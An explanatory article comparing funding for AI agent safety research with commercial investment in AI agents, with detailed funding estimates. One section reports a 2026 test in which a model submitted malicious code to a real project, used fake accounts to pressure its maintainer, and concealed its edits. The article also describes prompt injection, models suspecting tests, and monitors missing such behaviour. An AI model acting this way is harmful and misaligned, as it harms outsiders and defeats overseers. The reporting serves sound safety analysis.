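# Funding of AI agent safety research compared with commercial investment in AI agents

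## What is AI agent safety research, and what does it mean to call it underfunded?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Companies sell agents for customer service, software engineering and household errands, and are spending heavily to build better ones. Agent safety research is work to find, understand or prevent harm from agents, whether it comes from an agent's own actions, from people who misuse it or from the way several agents interact. Researchers often complain that this work gets far too little money compared with the development of agents as products.

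### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Most current agents are built on a language model, often the same one that answers questions in a chatbot. Software called scaffolding lets the model use tools, store notes and read the results of its actions. The defining feature of an agent, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), is that the language model decides during the task which actions to take, in which order and how many. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore produce different sequences of actions.

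Agency also comes in degrees. *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide published in April 2025 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a system as more agentic the more complex and open-ended its goals are, the more directly it acts without a person in between, and the better it adapts to surprises. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also splits agency into several dimensions, since each has its own implications for governance. There is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, so any figure for money "spent on agents" depends on which systems were counted as agents.

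The difference in risk shows up in ordinary tasks. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists booking flights among the errands that early web-browsing agents could run. If a traveller asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the likely failure is a wrong answer, which the traveller can check before spending anything. An agent given the same request opens the airline's site, signs in to the traveller's account, types in a passport number and pays with a stored card. If it misreads the date early on, it can buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day before the traveller notices. A fraudster may also have hidden text on a page the agent visits, instructing it to send the card details elsewhere (a trick called prompt injection). The airline, the bank and the email provider own the systems the agent uses, but they had no say in how well anyone tested it.

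### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

Suppose the fare has sold out, and the agent keeps looking for another way to get the ticket. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a far more serious case of this behaviour. It had set agents a standard security exercise in which they had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI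 company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds.

In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The institute was partly at fault. It had misconfigured the task in a number of runs so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules, had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, and had no monitor designed to watch the runs live. It also notes that the public cannot buy these models in that configuration. The incident is good evidence that an agent can behave this way, but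 not of how often agents do so in ordinary use.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the incident, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from that, so the researchers could edit the summary and see how the agent's behaviour changed. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 in place, it still went on with the attack in every sample. Adding a section that said not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. In Anthropic's own replays,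 Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

This gap between answers and actions is probably the best reason to treat agent safety as a separate subject. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 questions, as one would with a chatbot, could have been reassured. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may work less reliably on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but they don't have the information about Anthropic's training process needed to confirm this.

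They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models did the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four more models did so in between 0.3 and 8 per cent, and two never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

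### What the research covers, and where it shades into other things

Testing, as in the 100 scenarios, is the most familiar part of the field. Monitoring means watching agents at work and catching harmful steps, ideally before they take effect. This is difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Research on agent alignment studies whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, a definition taken from UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

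Agent security means protecting agents, and the systems they touch, from attackers. In the July test the attacker was an agent, Mythos 5, which planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding assistants might pick them up. Multi-agent safety deals with the failures that, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts it, arise when two or more agents interact. In a small instance from the July test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Governance research works on the rules and institutions that apply to agents. Kolt asks, for instance, who should pay when an agent causes damage (the user, the developer or a company in between) and whether agents should carry IDs so that investigators can trace an action to its source.

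The IAPS field guide instead groups measures by their intended outcome: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, and integration into society. Control includes ways to shut an agent down or undo its actions. According to the guide, many of the measures it lists were mainly theoretical and had undergone little testing.

Agent safety research is hard to separate from general AI safety research because the same model can run as a chatbot or as an agent. A project on training honest models, for example, is relevant to both, and its grant application might not mention agents. Counting only projects with "agent" in the description therefore gives a small total, while counting everything that could make agents safer includes most of technical AI safety.

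In agent security, safety research is hard to separate from commercial investment. Kumari describes a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that combines software for tracking and limiting an agent's actions with a separate hardware watchdog that the agent cannot override. Academic researchers on control study much the same problem. Nvidia's spending on the platform could be counted as either safety research or commercial investment, and the choice changes both totals in the comparison.

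### Three claims inside one word

People who call agent safety research underfunded may mean that it gets much less money than commercial work on agents, that it gets less than it should, or that an extra dollar given to it now would do a great deal of good. The second is the strict meaning of "underfunded", that spending is below the amount at which another dollar would stop being worth its cost. Donors care about the third.

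Let C be a year's commercial investment in agents, S the same year's spending on agent safety research, and B(S) the dollar value of the harm that this research prevents. Claim (a) is that the funding ratio, C/S, is large. Claim (b) is that S is smaller than S\*, the level of spending at which one more dollar prevents one dollar of harm, so that B′(S\*) = 1. Claim (c) is that B′(S), the harm prevented by the next dollar at today's level of spending, is far above 1. Only claim (a) involves commercial investment. If each extra dollar does less good than the one before, (c) implies (b), but not the reverse.

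Claim (a) can be true when (b) and (c) are false. Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on agents that only book meeting rooms. The agents sometimes double-book, which would cost their users $5 million a year if nobody worked on the problem. Researchers with a budget of $2 million a year have cut those losses to $100,000. The cheapest fix still available costs $300,000 a year. The funding ratio is 500 to 1, so (a) is true. But the next fix would cost three times as much as all the remaining harm, so it isn't worth buying, and (b) and (c) are false.

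Suppose the same agents pay invoices instead, their remaining errors cost $50 million a year, and the $300,000 fix would prevent a tenth of that loss. The ratio is still 500 to 1, but each extra dollar prevents about $17 of harm, and all three claims hold. If the fix prevented only $330,000 of losses, or $1.10 of harm per dollar, it would still be worth buying, but no donor would be excited to fund it, so (b) would be true and (c) false.

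The ratio still has some use. Heavy investment usually means more agents working on more systems, so more can go wrong. There is also reason to suspect that companies left to themselves will spend too little on safety. A seller has a strong incentive to fix failures that its customers notice, but a weaker one to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, such as the maintainer in the July incident. Both points are about harm, however, so getting from (a) to the other two requires evidence about harm and about what research can do to prevent it.

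### Who has said it, and in what words

Relatively few statements are explicitly about agents rather than AI safety in general. In March 2025 Kolt described efforts to govern agents as "still in their infancy". Kolt had co-led the AI Agent Index, a survey of 67 deployed agents, which found that fewer than 20 per cent of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10 per cent reported external safety tests. These figures measure disclosure, and some developers may have done work that they did not publish.

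The IAPS field guide, published a month later, made the most direct claim of neglect. It reported that only "a small number of researchers" were working on the governance of agents, mainly in civil society organisations, public research institutes and frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), and that the field "remains relatively neglected compared to other areas of AI governance". People cite sentences like this to support claim (a), but the guide compares the field with the rest of AI governance and measures neglect by the number of people working on it. It comes closer to claim (c) when it describes a "tremendous opportunity and need" for researchers to join, though this too is mainly a call for people. It also acknowledges that some organisations had begun to fund the area.

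The guide is also dated. Its benchmark results are from December 2024, when agents failed most tasks that take a person more than an hour, and IAPS's *AI Agent Governance* page noted that the length of tasks agents could complete was doubling every few months. Since then, IAPS has surveyed experts on research priorities, and funders have offered $10 million in a single call for multi-agent research.

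*Preparing for AI Agent Governance* is a research agenda from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. It contrasts soaring investment in AI with how little anyone knows about how people will use agents and what the effects will be. It lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones, and asks policymakers to gather evidence before they write detailed rules. The agenda supports more research but doesn't specify how much more.

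By the summer of 2026, critics mostly complained that safety work was not keeping pace with AI capabilities. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, warned that AI capabilities were "advancing faster than our ability to reliably control them". Researchers quoted in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) said the leading companies were too focused on building more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observed that even for single agents, scientists often have no agreed way to describe failures or measure how common they are. Anthropic responded to the July test by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable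 agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

A field can fall behind because it lacks money, people or access to the models, or because the problem is hard, so statements about its speed do not establish (b) or (c). To find (b) stated plainly, one has to look to writing on AI safety as a whole. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a post in the economist's newsletter Platypus Economics, concludes that society should spend "a lot more than we are now". It relies on a framework by the growth economist Chad Jones, who has since gone to work at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford. The post weighs the risk of catastrophe from very powerful AI, and the calculation would be different for agents that book flights and pay invoices.

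## How much money goes into commercial AI agents?

Calculating the funding ratio, C/S, requires a figure for C, the money that goes into commercial agents in a year. Quoted figures range from under $5 billion to $2.75 trillion, mostly because they measure different layers of the industry: start-ups that sell agents, business software that contains them, companies that train the underlying models, and the chips and data centres that run everything.

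The layers overlap, so adding them together counts some money more than once. Suppose an airline pays a start-up $100 for an agent that handles refunds. The start-up might pay $40 of that to a model developer, the developer $25 to a cloud company, and the cloud company $15 to a chipmaker. Sales across the four layers come to $180, though the airline spent only $100. Sales also differ from investment. The airline's $100 is a sale, but if investors had earlier paid the start-up $1,000 for shares, that would be investment, and the start-up might take years to spend it. Many of the largest published figures are forecasts of what customers will buy.

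### Start-ups that sell agents

New Market Pitch's *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026*, which has the narrowest count, reports that investors paid $4.74 billion for shares in 58 companies in the twelve months to June 2026. The company sells market reports, but it publishes its rules and every deal on its list, so outsiders can check the total. It counts only companies that devote more than 80 per cent of their activity to software that plans and completes multi-step tasks. It excludes copilots (assistants that help a person with a task), broader AI companies that offer agents as one feature, funding rounds under $300,000 and rounds of undisclosed size.

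Three rounds make up almost half the total: $1 billion for Cognition, which makes a software-engineering agent, and $950 million and $350 million for Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Deciding whether a company like Cognition qualifies can therefore change the total by a fifth. Rounds of $50 million or less add up to only $1.04 billion. The list also includes at least three start-ups that sell security for agents (Manifold, General Analysis and CodeIntegrity), which raised $23 million between them. Like Nvidia's monitoring platform, their work could count on either side of the comparison.

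At the other extreme, CallSphere's *Agentic AI Funding Reaches $12 Billion in Q1 2026* reports $12 billion in a single quarter. That is almost 13 times the $951 million total of the deals New Market Pitch lists for the same quarter.

CallSphere, a vendor, attributes its $12 billion figure to PitchBook, CB Insights and Crunchbase, three companies that keep databases of venture deals. It also says this was about 40 per cent of all venture capital invested in AI that quarter, which implies a total of only $30 billion. PitchBook's total for the quarter was $255.5 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*. At least one of CallSphere's numbers must be wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on the $12 billion. Still, the figure isn't absurd as a broad count, because PitchBook assigned $22 billion of the quarter's total to "vertical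 applications", meaning AI products for a particular industry, and half of that could count as agents under a generous definition.

Counting more start-ups doesn't bring the total close to $12 billion a quarter. Moklabs' *AI Startup Fundraising Landscape Q1 2026* (2026) gives $5.99 billion across 213 rounds for all of 2025. That is more than three times as many rounds as New Market Pitch found in its twelve months, but only about 25% more money, so most of the extra rounds were probably small. The $12 billion figure almost certainly has to include big companies that sell agents alongside other things.

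The main databases don't give a clear figure for AI agents. PitchBook's *Access AI/ML Investment Landscape* sorts AI deals into vertical applications and horizontal platforms (which serve many industries), and an agent company could fall into either group. Analysts don't seem to share a working definition of an agent company, though they do seem to share one of an AI company, since their totals for AI as a whole are close. Crunchbase counted $102 billion raised by AI start-ups in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku. Polski rynek VC schłodzony*. CB Insights counted $103.3 billion, as reported in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

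Totals for start-up investment also leave out acquisitions. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding On Track To Double 2024's Record Total Of $108B* (2025) lists three from the third quarter of 2025. Workday bought Sana Labs for $1.1 billion, NiCE bought Cognigy for $955 million and Atlassian bought The Browser Company for $610 million. Most of the money in such a purchase goes to the previous shareholders, not to building agents, but the prices show how much established software companies will pay to have their own agents. The start-up totals also leave out what these companies spend on developing agents in-house.

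### Software that contains agents

The most quoted figures for customers' spending come from Gartner, a research firm that forecasts technology markets. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion that year, up 47 per cent on 2025. Infrastructure accounted for $1.43 trillion of this, services for $586 billion and software for $453 billion. The published table doesn't list agents separately. Gartner's November forecast raises the 2026 total to $2.75 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*.

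Gartner forecast in December 2025 that spending on "agentic" software would reach $201.9 billion in 2026, up 141 per cent in a year, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026). The figure comes from detailed tables that only Gartner's clients can read. The public version, which Gartner (2026) released in January, has a total of $2.53 trillion for all AI and, again, no line for agents. The agent figure often appears beside a total for all AI from a later forecast. *Global AI spending to hit $2.59 trillion in 2026, says Gartner forecast* (Gülen, 2026) gives both, which makes them look like parts of the same forecast. By June, a slightly higher figure of $206.5 billion, which Digital Applied (2026) attributes to Gartner, was in circulation.

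The bigger difficulty is that Gartner appears to count the full price of any software that includes an agent toward the $202 billion. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for personnel software, and the vendor adds an agent that books annual leave. Spending on "software with agentic AI" would rise by $1 million, although the company pays no more than before and its staff may never use the agent. Gartner's (2026) forecast for one part of the market supports this reading. Gartner expects spending on supply chain software with agentic capabilities to grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030, and that sum covers software that merely includes assistants or simple agents.

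Gartner's other predictions fit this reading. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 per cent of business applications would contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. Yet only about 17 per cent of organisations had deployed agents, according to a Gartner figure quoted by Digital Applied. Vendors seem to be adding agents to their products faster than customers are deploying them. In the best case in the same August release, agentic AI would bring in just over $450 billion a year of business application revenue by 2035. Less than a year later, Gartner's client tables forecast that spending on agentic AI inside business software would reach $1 trillion by 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026). Gartner may have become more optimistic, but the size of the increase suggests that the tables also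 include more of each product's price.

Firms that try to count agents as a separate product get far smaller numbers. Software Strategies Blog collects four such estimates. Three put the 2025 market between $7.1 billion and $7.6 billion, and in the fourth, the consultancy Deloitte expected $8.5 billion in 2026. Gartner's figure is roughly 25 times as large.

In July 2026, Gartner created a separate category for agents and assistants. It moved those that work across different kinds of software out of its AI software category and added consumer products, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. In November, Gartner forecast that spending in the new category would grow from $30 billion in 2026 to $67 billion in 2027, according to Business Standard.

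In 2026 this $30 billion category consists almost entirely of assistants, although it looks like the line for agents that the earlier tables lacked. In the July tables, as Software Strategies Blog reports them, agents that work across several vendors' software account for $347 million and consumer agents for $26.9 million, together a little over 1 per cent of the category. Agents inside existing business software, which make up the $202 billion, remain under AI software. Quoting the $30 billion as spending on agents therefore overstates Gartner's estimate for agents in that category by a factor of about 80.

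### Companies that train the models

Frontier developers raise far more than agent start-ups. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture funding worldwide, according to CB Insights data in Коммерсантъ. Most of OpenAI's total came from one $122 billion financing, which *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) dates to the first quarter. All developers of language models raised $93.1 billion in 2025, according to CB Insights' *State of AI 2025* (2026).

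These sums are investment, but sales have also grown quickly. According to Crowdfund Insider, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $12 billion in July 2025, and the company expected to burn about $8 billion in cash that year. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd says the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026.

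Todd's count is hard to reconcile with Gartner's tables. Business Standard reports that Gartner's November figure for all spending on generative AI models in 2026 was $28 billion. Adding all spending on agents and assistants brings the total to only $58 billion. Annualised revenue exceeds actual revenue when a company is growing, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Either Gartner counts much of the developers' revenue in another category, perhaps software, or its estimate for models is too low. In both cases, Gartner's figure for models is a poor guide to what customers pay the developers.

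### Chips and data centres

Gülen reports that in April 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending plans for 2026 to about $725 billion. Most of this is for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, and some is for work unrelated to AI. The research firm CreditSights had estimated that about 75 per cent of an earlier total of $602 billion was for AI, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $4.05T AI forecast and Forrester's Predictions 2027* (2026). The same share of $725 billion would be about $540 billion.

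Sales by the chipmaker Nvidia are one check on the scale of investment. Its data centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Software Strategies Blog.

Gartner's November forecast for AI infrastructure in 2026 is much higher, at $1.56 trillion, partly because it includes far more buyers and products, including consumers' phones and laptops with AI chips. It also counts some hardware twice, because a chip is counted when the server maker buys it and again in the price of the server. Software Strategies Blog repeats Gartner's caution that the forecast covers the whole supply chain, and advises against reading it as the budget of final customers.

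Much of this construction is a bet on future demand. In October 2026 Gartner warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could lose value by 2030 because AI revenue would be too low to pay for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026). High data centre spending in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how many agents are in use that year.

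### How much of the models and chips belongs to agents?

Chatbots and agents share models and data centres, so there is no single correct way to divide the cost between them. A sheep farmer has the same problem dividing the cost of feed between wool and meat.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and run. Agents use 70 per cent of its computing time but bring in only 40 per cent of its revenue, and the developer would have spent $800 million on the model even if agents didn't exist. One could reasonably attribute $700 million to agents based on their share of computing time, $400 million based on their share of revenue, or $200 million based on the spending they added.

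Gartner estimates that agentic work accounted for 5 per cent of spending on generative AI models in 2025 and will account for 50 per cent by 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog. If the share rises steadily, it would be between 8 and 14 per cent in 2026, depending on whether it grows by a constant factor or a constant number of points. Applying those percentages to the $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in nine months gives $18 billion to $32 billion for agents. But investors buy stock for its future earnings, so the 2030 percentage may be fairer, and it gives about $114 billion. These are rough calculations based on a forecast, and the result can vary sixfold depending on which percentage is used.

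The growth of agents is easier to establish than their share of hardware spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all AI chips sold to date. Newer chips explain much of the increase, and Epoch expects the pace to slow. The estimate measures what the chips could do if their owners used them for agents. Owners can use the same chips for chatbots, so the estimate doesn't show how much hardware spending to attribute to agents.

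### Low, middle and high definitions

The table gives one usable figure for each definition. The low figure is a lower bound because it is the only one limited to companies that make little besides agents. The middle figure is a sales forecast, which strictly speaking should not be mixed with investment in the funding ratio, but it is the most widely quoted estimate meant to cover agents across the economy. The high figure is planned capital spending, a better choice than Gartner's $2.75 trillion for all AI, which includes phones and counts some hardware twice.

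| Definition | Amount | Kind of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: shares sold by specialist agent start-ups (New Market Pitch) | $4.7 billion, July 2025 to June 2026 | Investment | Omits frontier developers and large software companies |
| Middle: business software with agentic features (Software Strategies Blog, from Gartner's tables) | $202 billion, 2026 | Forecast of sales | Probably includes the price of whole products |
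| High: capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta (Gülen) | About $725 billion, 2026 | Planned investment | Covers chatbots and work unrelated to AI |

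## How much do foundations and governments spend on agent safety research?

The other half of the funding ratio is S, a year's spending on agent safety research. Very few funders publish a separate figure for agents, so the best starting point is to take what foundations and governments give to AI safety as a whole and estimate how much of it concerns agents. AI companies' spending on their own safety teams is additional to this funding.

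The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The estimates for 2026 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion from foundations and donor funds alone.

### What the foundations give

Manifund runs a website where donors fund safety projects in public, and it keeps a list of the field's funders, including itself. The table gives the list's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. Manifund warns that many of them are guesses based on public information, and the last column shows why.

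| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess, from $130 million of grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
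| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published list of recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
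| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Rough estimate for a fund launched in August |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mostly distributes money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It supplied 72 per cent of the 2025 total and should supply 54 per cent in 2026, so any error in its figure affects the total more than errors in all the small funders' figures.

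Manifund got $409 million for 2025 by adding up two public lists of Coefficient Giving's grants, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). The sum may include grants unrelated to AI, and the lists also omit some grants. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. (Fieldbuilding means training, events and other ways to bring people into the field.) This figure is probably better, though narrower.

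Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to the same work in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Outsiders can't yet check most of this, because the two public lists show only $287 million for 2026. They omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

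The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience" in June 2026, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. The foundation uses "resilience" to cover defence against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of the models. Manifund also cites a report from late September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes. To reach $250 million for AI safety within the year, it would have to pay out more on safety alone than it had paid out in total by late September, or count grants it has approved but not yet paid.

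Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from the summer of 2026, put Longview's figure for the year at about $350 million. It doubled the six-month increase in a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. By November, Manifund had replaced this estimate with $200 million, the target on Longview's hiring page. This change of method lowered the bulletin's total by about $150 million.

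The $100 million listed for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it plans to give across all its interests, which include animal welfare and democracy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent projects, is listed at $40 million, but the estimate in Manifund's own grants database, Trace, is $25 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is much more reliable because the fund publishes each recommendation. In 2026 it recommended 115 grants worth $63.1 million in its main round, after predicting $14 million to $28 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying $34.1 million of this and Moskovitz is paying the rest. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. The 2026 figure for Schmidt Sciences is a guess because it had not announced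 any winners from its three calls for proposals that year.

The total roughly tripled in a year. About two-thirds of the growth came from funders that had already given in 2025, and another fifth came from the OpenAI Foundation. According to the summer version of the bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many large donors. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has pledged the €50 million behind the GTR fund.

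### Double counting and money for later years

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes small grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $2.8 million through Manifund's website in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share a panel of evaluators.

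Even if every dollar BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the total funding. Moskovitz's contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons add about $34 million more, if Coefficient's billion already includes them. There may be other overlaps that outsiders can't see. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and some of those donors may also appear elsewhere in the table. Manifund thinks the repeats don't change the overall picture, and the traceable overlaps support that view.

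Adding up announcements from the organisations that receive the money makes double counting much worse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn had also funded the AI Safety Fund. A dollar from Schmidt Sciences could therefore be counted three times, in the totals for Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and FAR.AI.

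A larger problem is that funders usually report what they committed during the year, while recipients may spend it over several. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, the research group whose estimate of agent capacity appeared earlier. These commitments add up to more than $138 million in 2026, but they pay for about $58 million of work a year if both organisations spend evenly.

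A rough correction for the whole field is to assume that every grant lasts two years, with half spent in the year of the award. Spending in 2026 would then be half of what funders committed in 2025 plus half of what they committed in 2026, or about $1.2 billion instead of $1.85 billion. When giving grows this fast, commitments are much larger than spending on research in the same year.

Totals across many years can lead to a bigger mistake. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported in November Weiss-Blatt's finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Weiss-Blatt's October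 2026 tally is $2.879 billion, which combines past and projected giving.

That makes it unsuitable as a value for S. Suppose a donor gives $20 million a year for five years and promises $100 million for the sixth. The tally would be $200 million, although the donor has never given more than $20 million in a year. Manifund's estimates for 2025 and 2026 come to $2.4 billion, so $2.879 billion is plausible as a sum over several years but far too high for a single year. Trace, which goes back to 2007, has a larger total of $3.5 billion.

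Projected money may also never arrive. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that this had happened. Many of the groups Weiss-Blatt tracks campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Sacks used the tally in a debate about political influence, where their budgets are relevant, but much of that money doesn't pay for research.

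### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the July 2026 test of Mythos 5, is the best-funded public body that tests frontier models, according to a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint. The piece gives its funding as £240 million awarded in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. Readers could easily take these as separate sums, or assume that the award funds the annual budget and would last less than four years.

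In October 2025 the UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), published its research plans to 2030. They give the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years. The annual budget was therefore due to fall by 9 per cent, before inflation, and then stay flat. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations.

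A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If it spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to about £100 million a year, or $130 million at $1.30 to the pound.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, according to Mint. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were likely to oppose it strongly and that Republican leaders were sceptical, so the higher figure should not be counted in any total for 2026.

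CAISI's budget is only part of what the US government spends. AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, pays American universities for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work inside. Manifund puts each award at about $1.5 million over one year, so seven would exceed CAISI's annual budget.

The UK institute's Alignment Project pools public and private money in a fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Adding the full fund to the foundations' totals would count part of it twice.

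Headline figures for "AI security" are a poor guide to spending on safety research. *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the UK's autumn 2026 Budget. Of this, £165 million is for protection against biological threats, £70 million is for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million is for a National Cyber Shield. Only the remaining £120 million, for the AI Security Institute, is clearly for studying AI systems and their risks. The Treasury plans to use agents in the Cyber Shield to defend networks, so one could argue that the £60 million should be counted as money spent on buying agents rather than on safety research.

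### Money meant for agents

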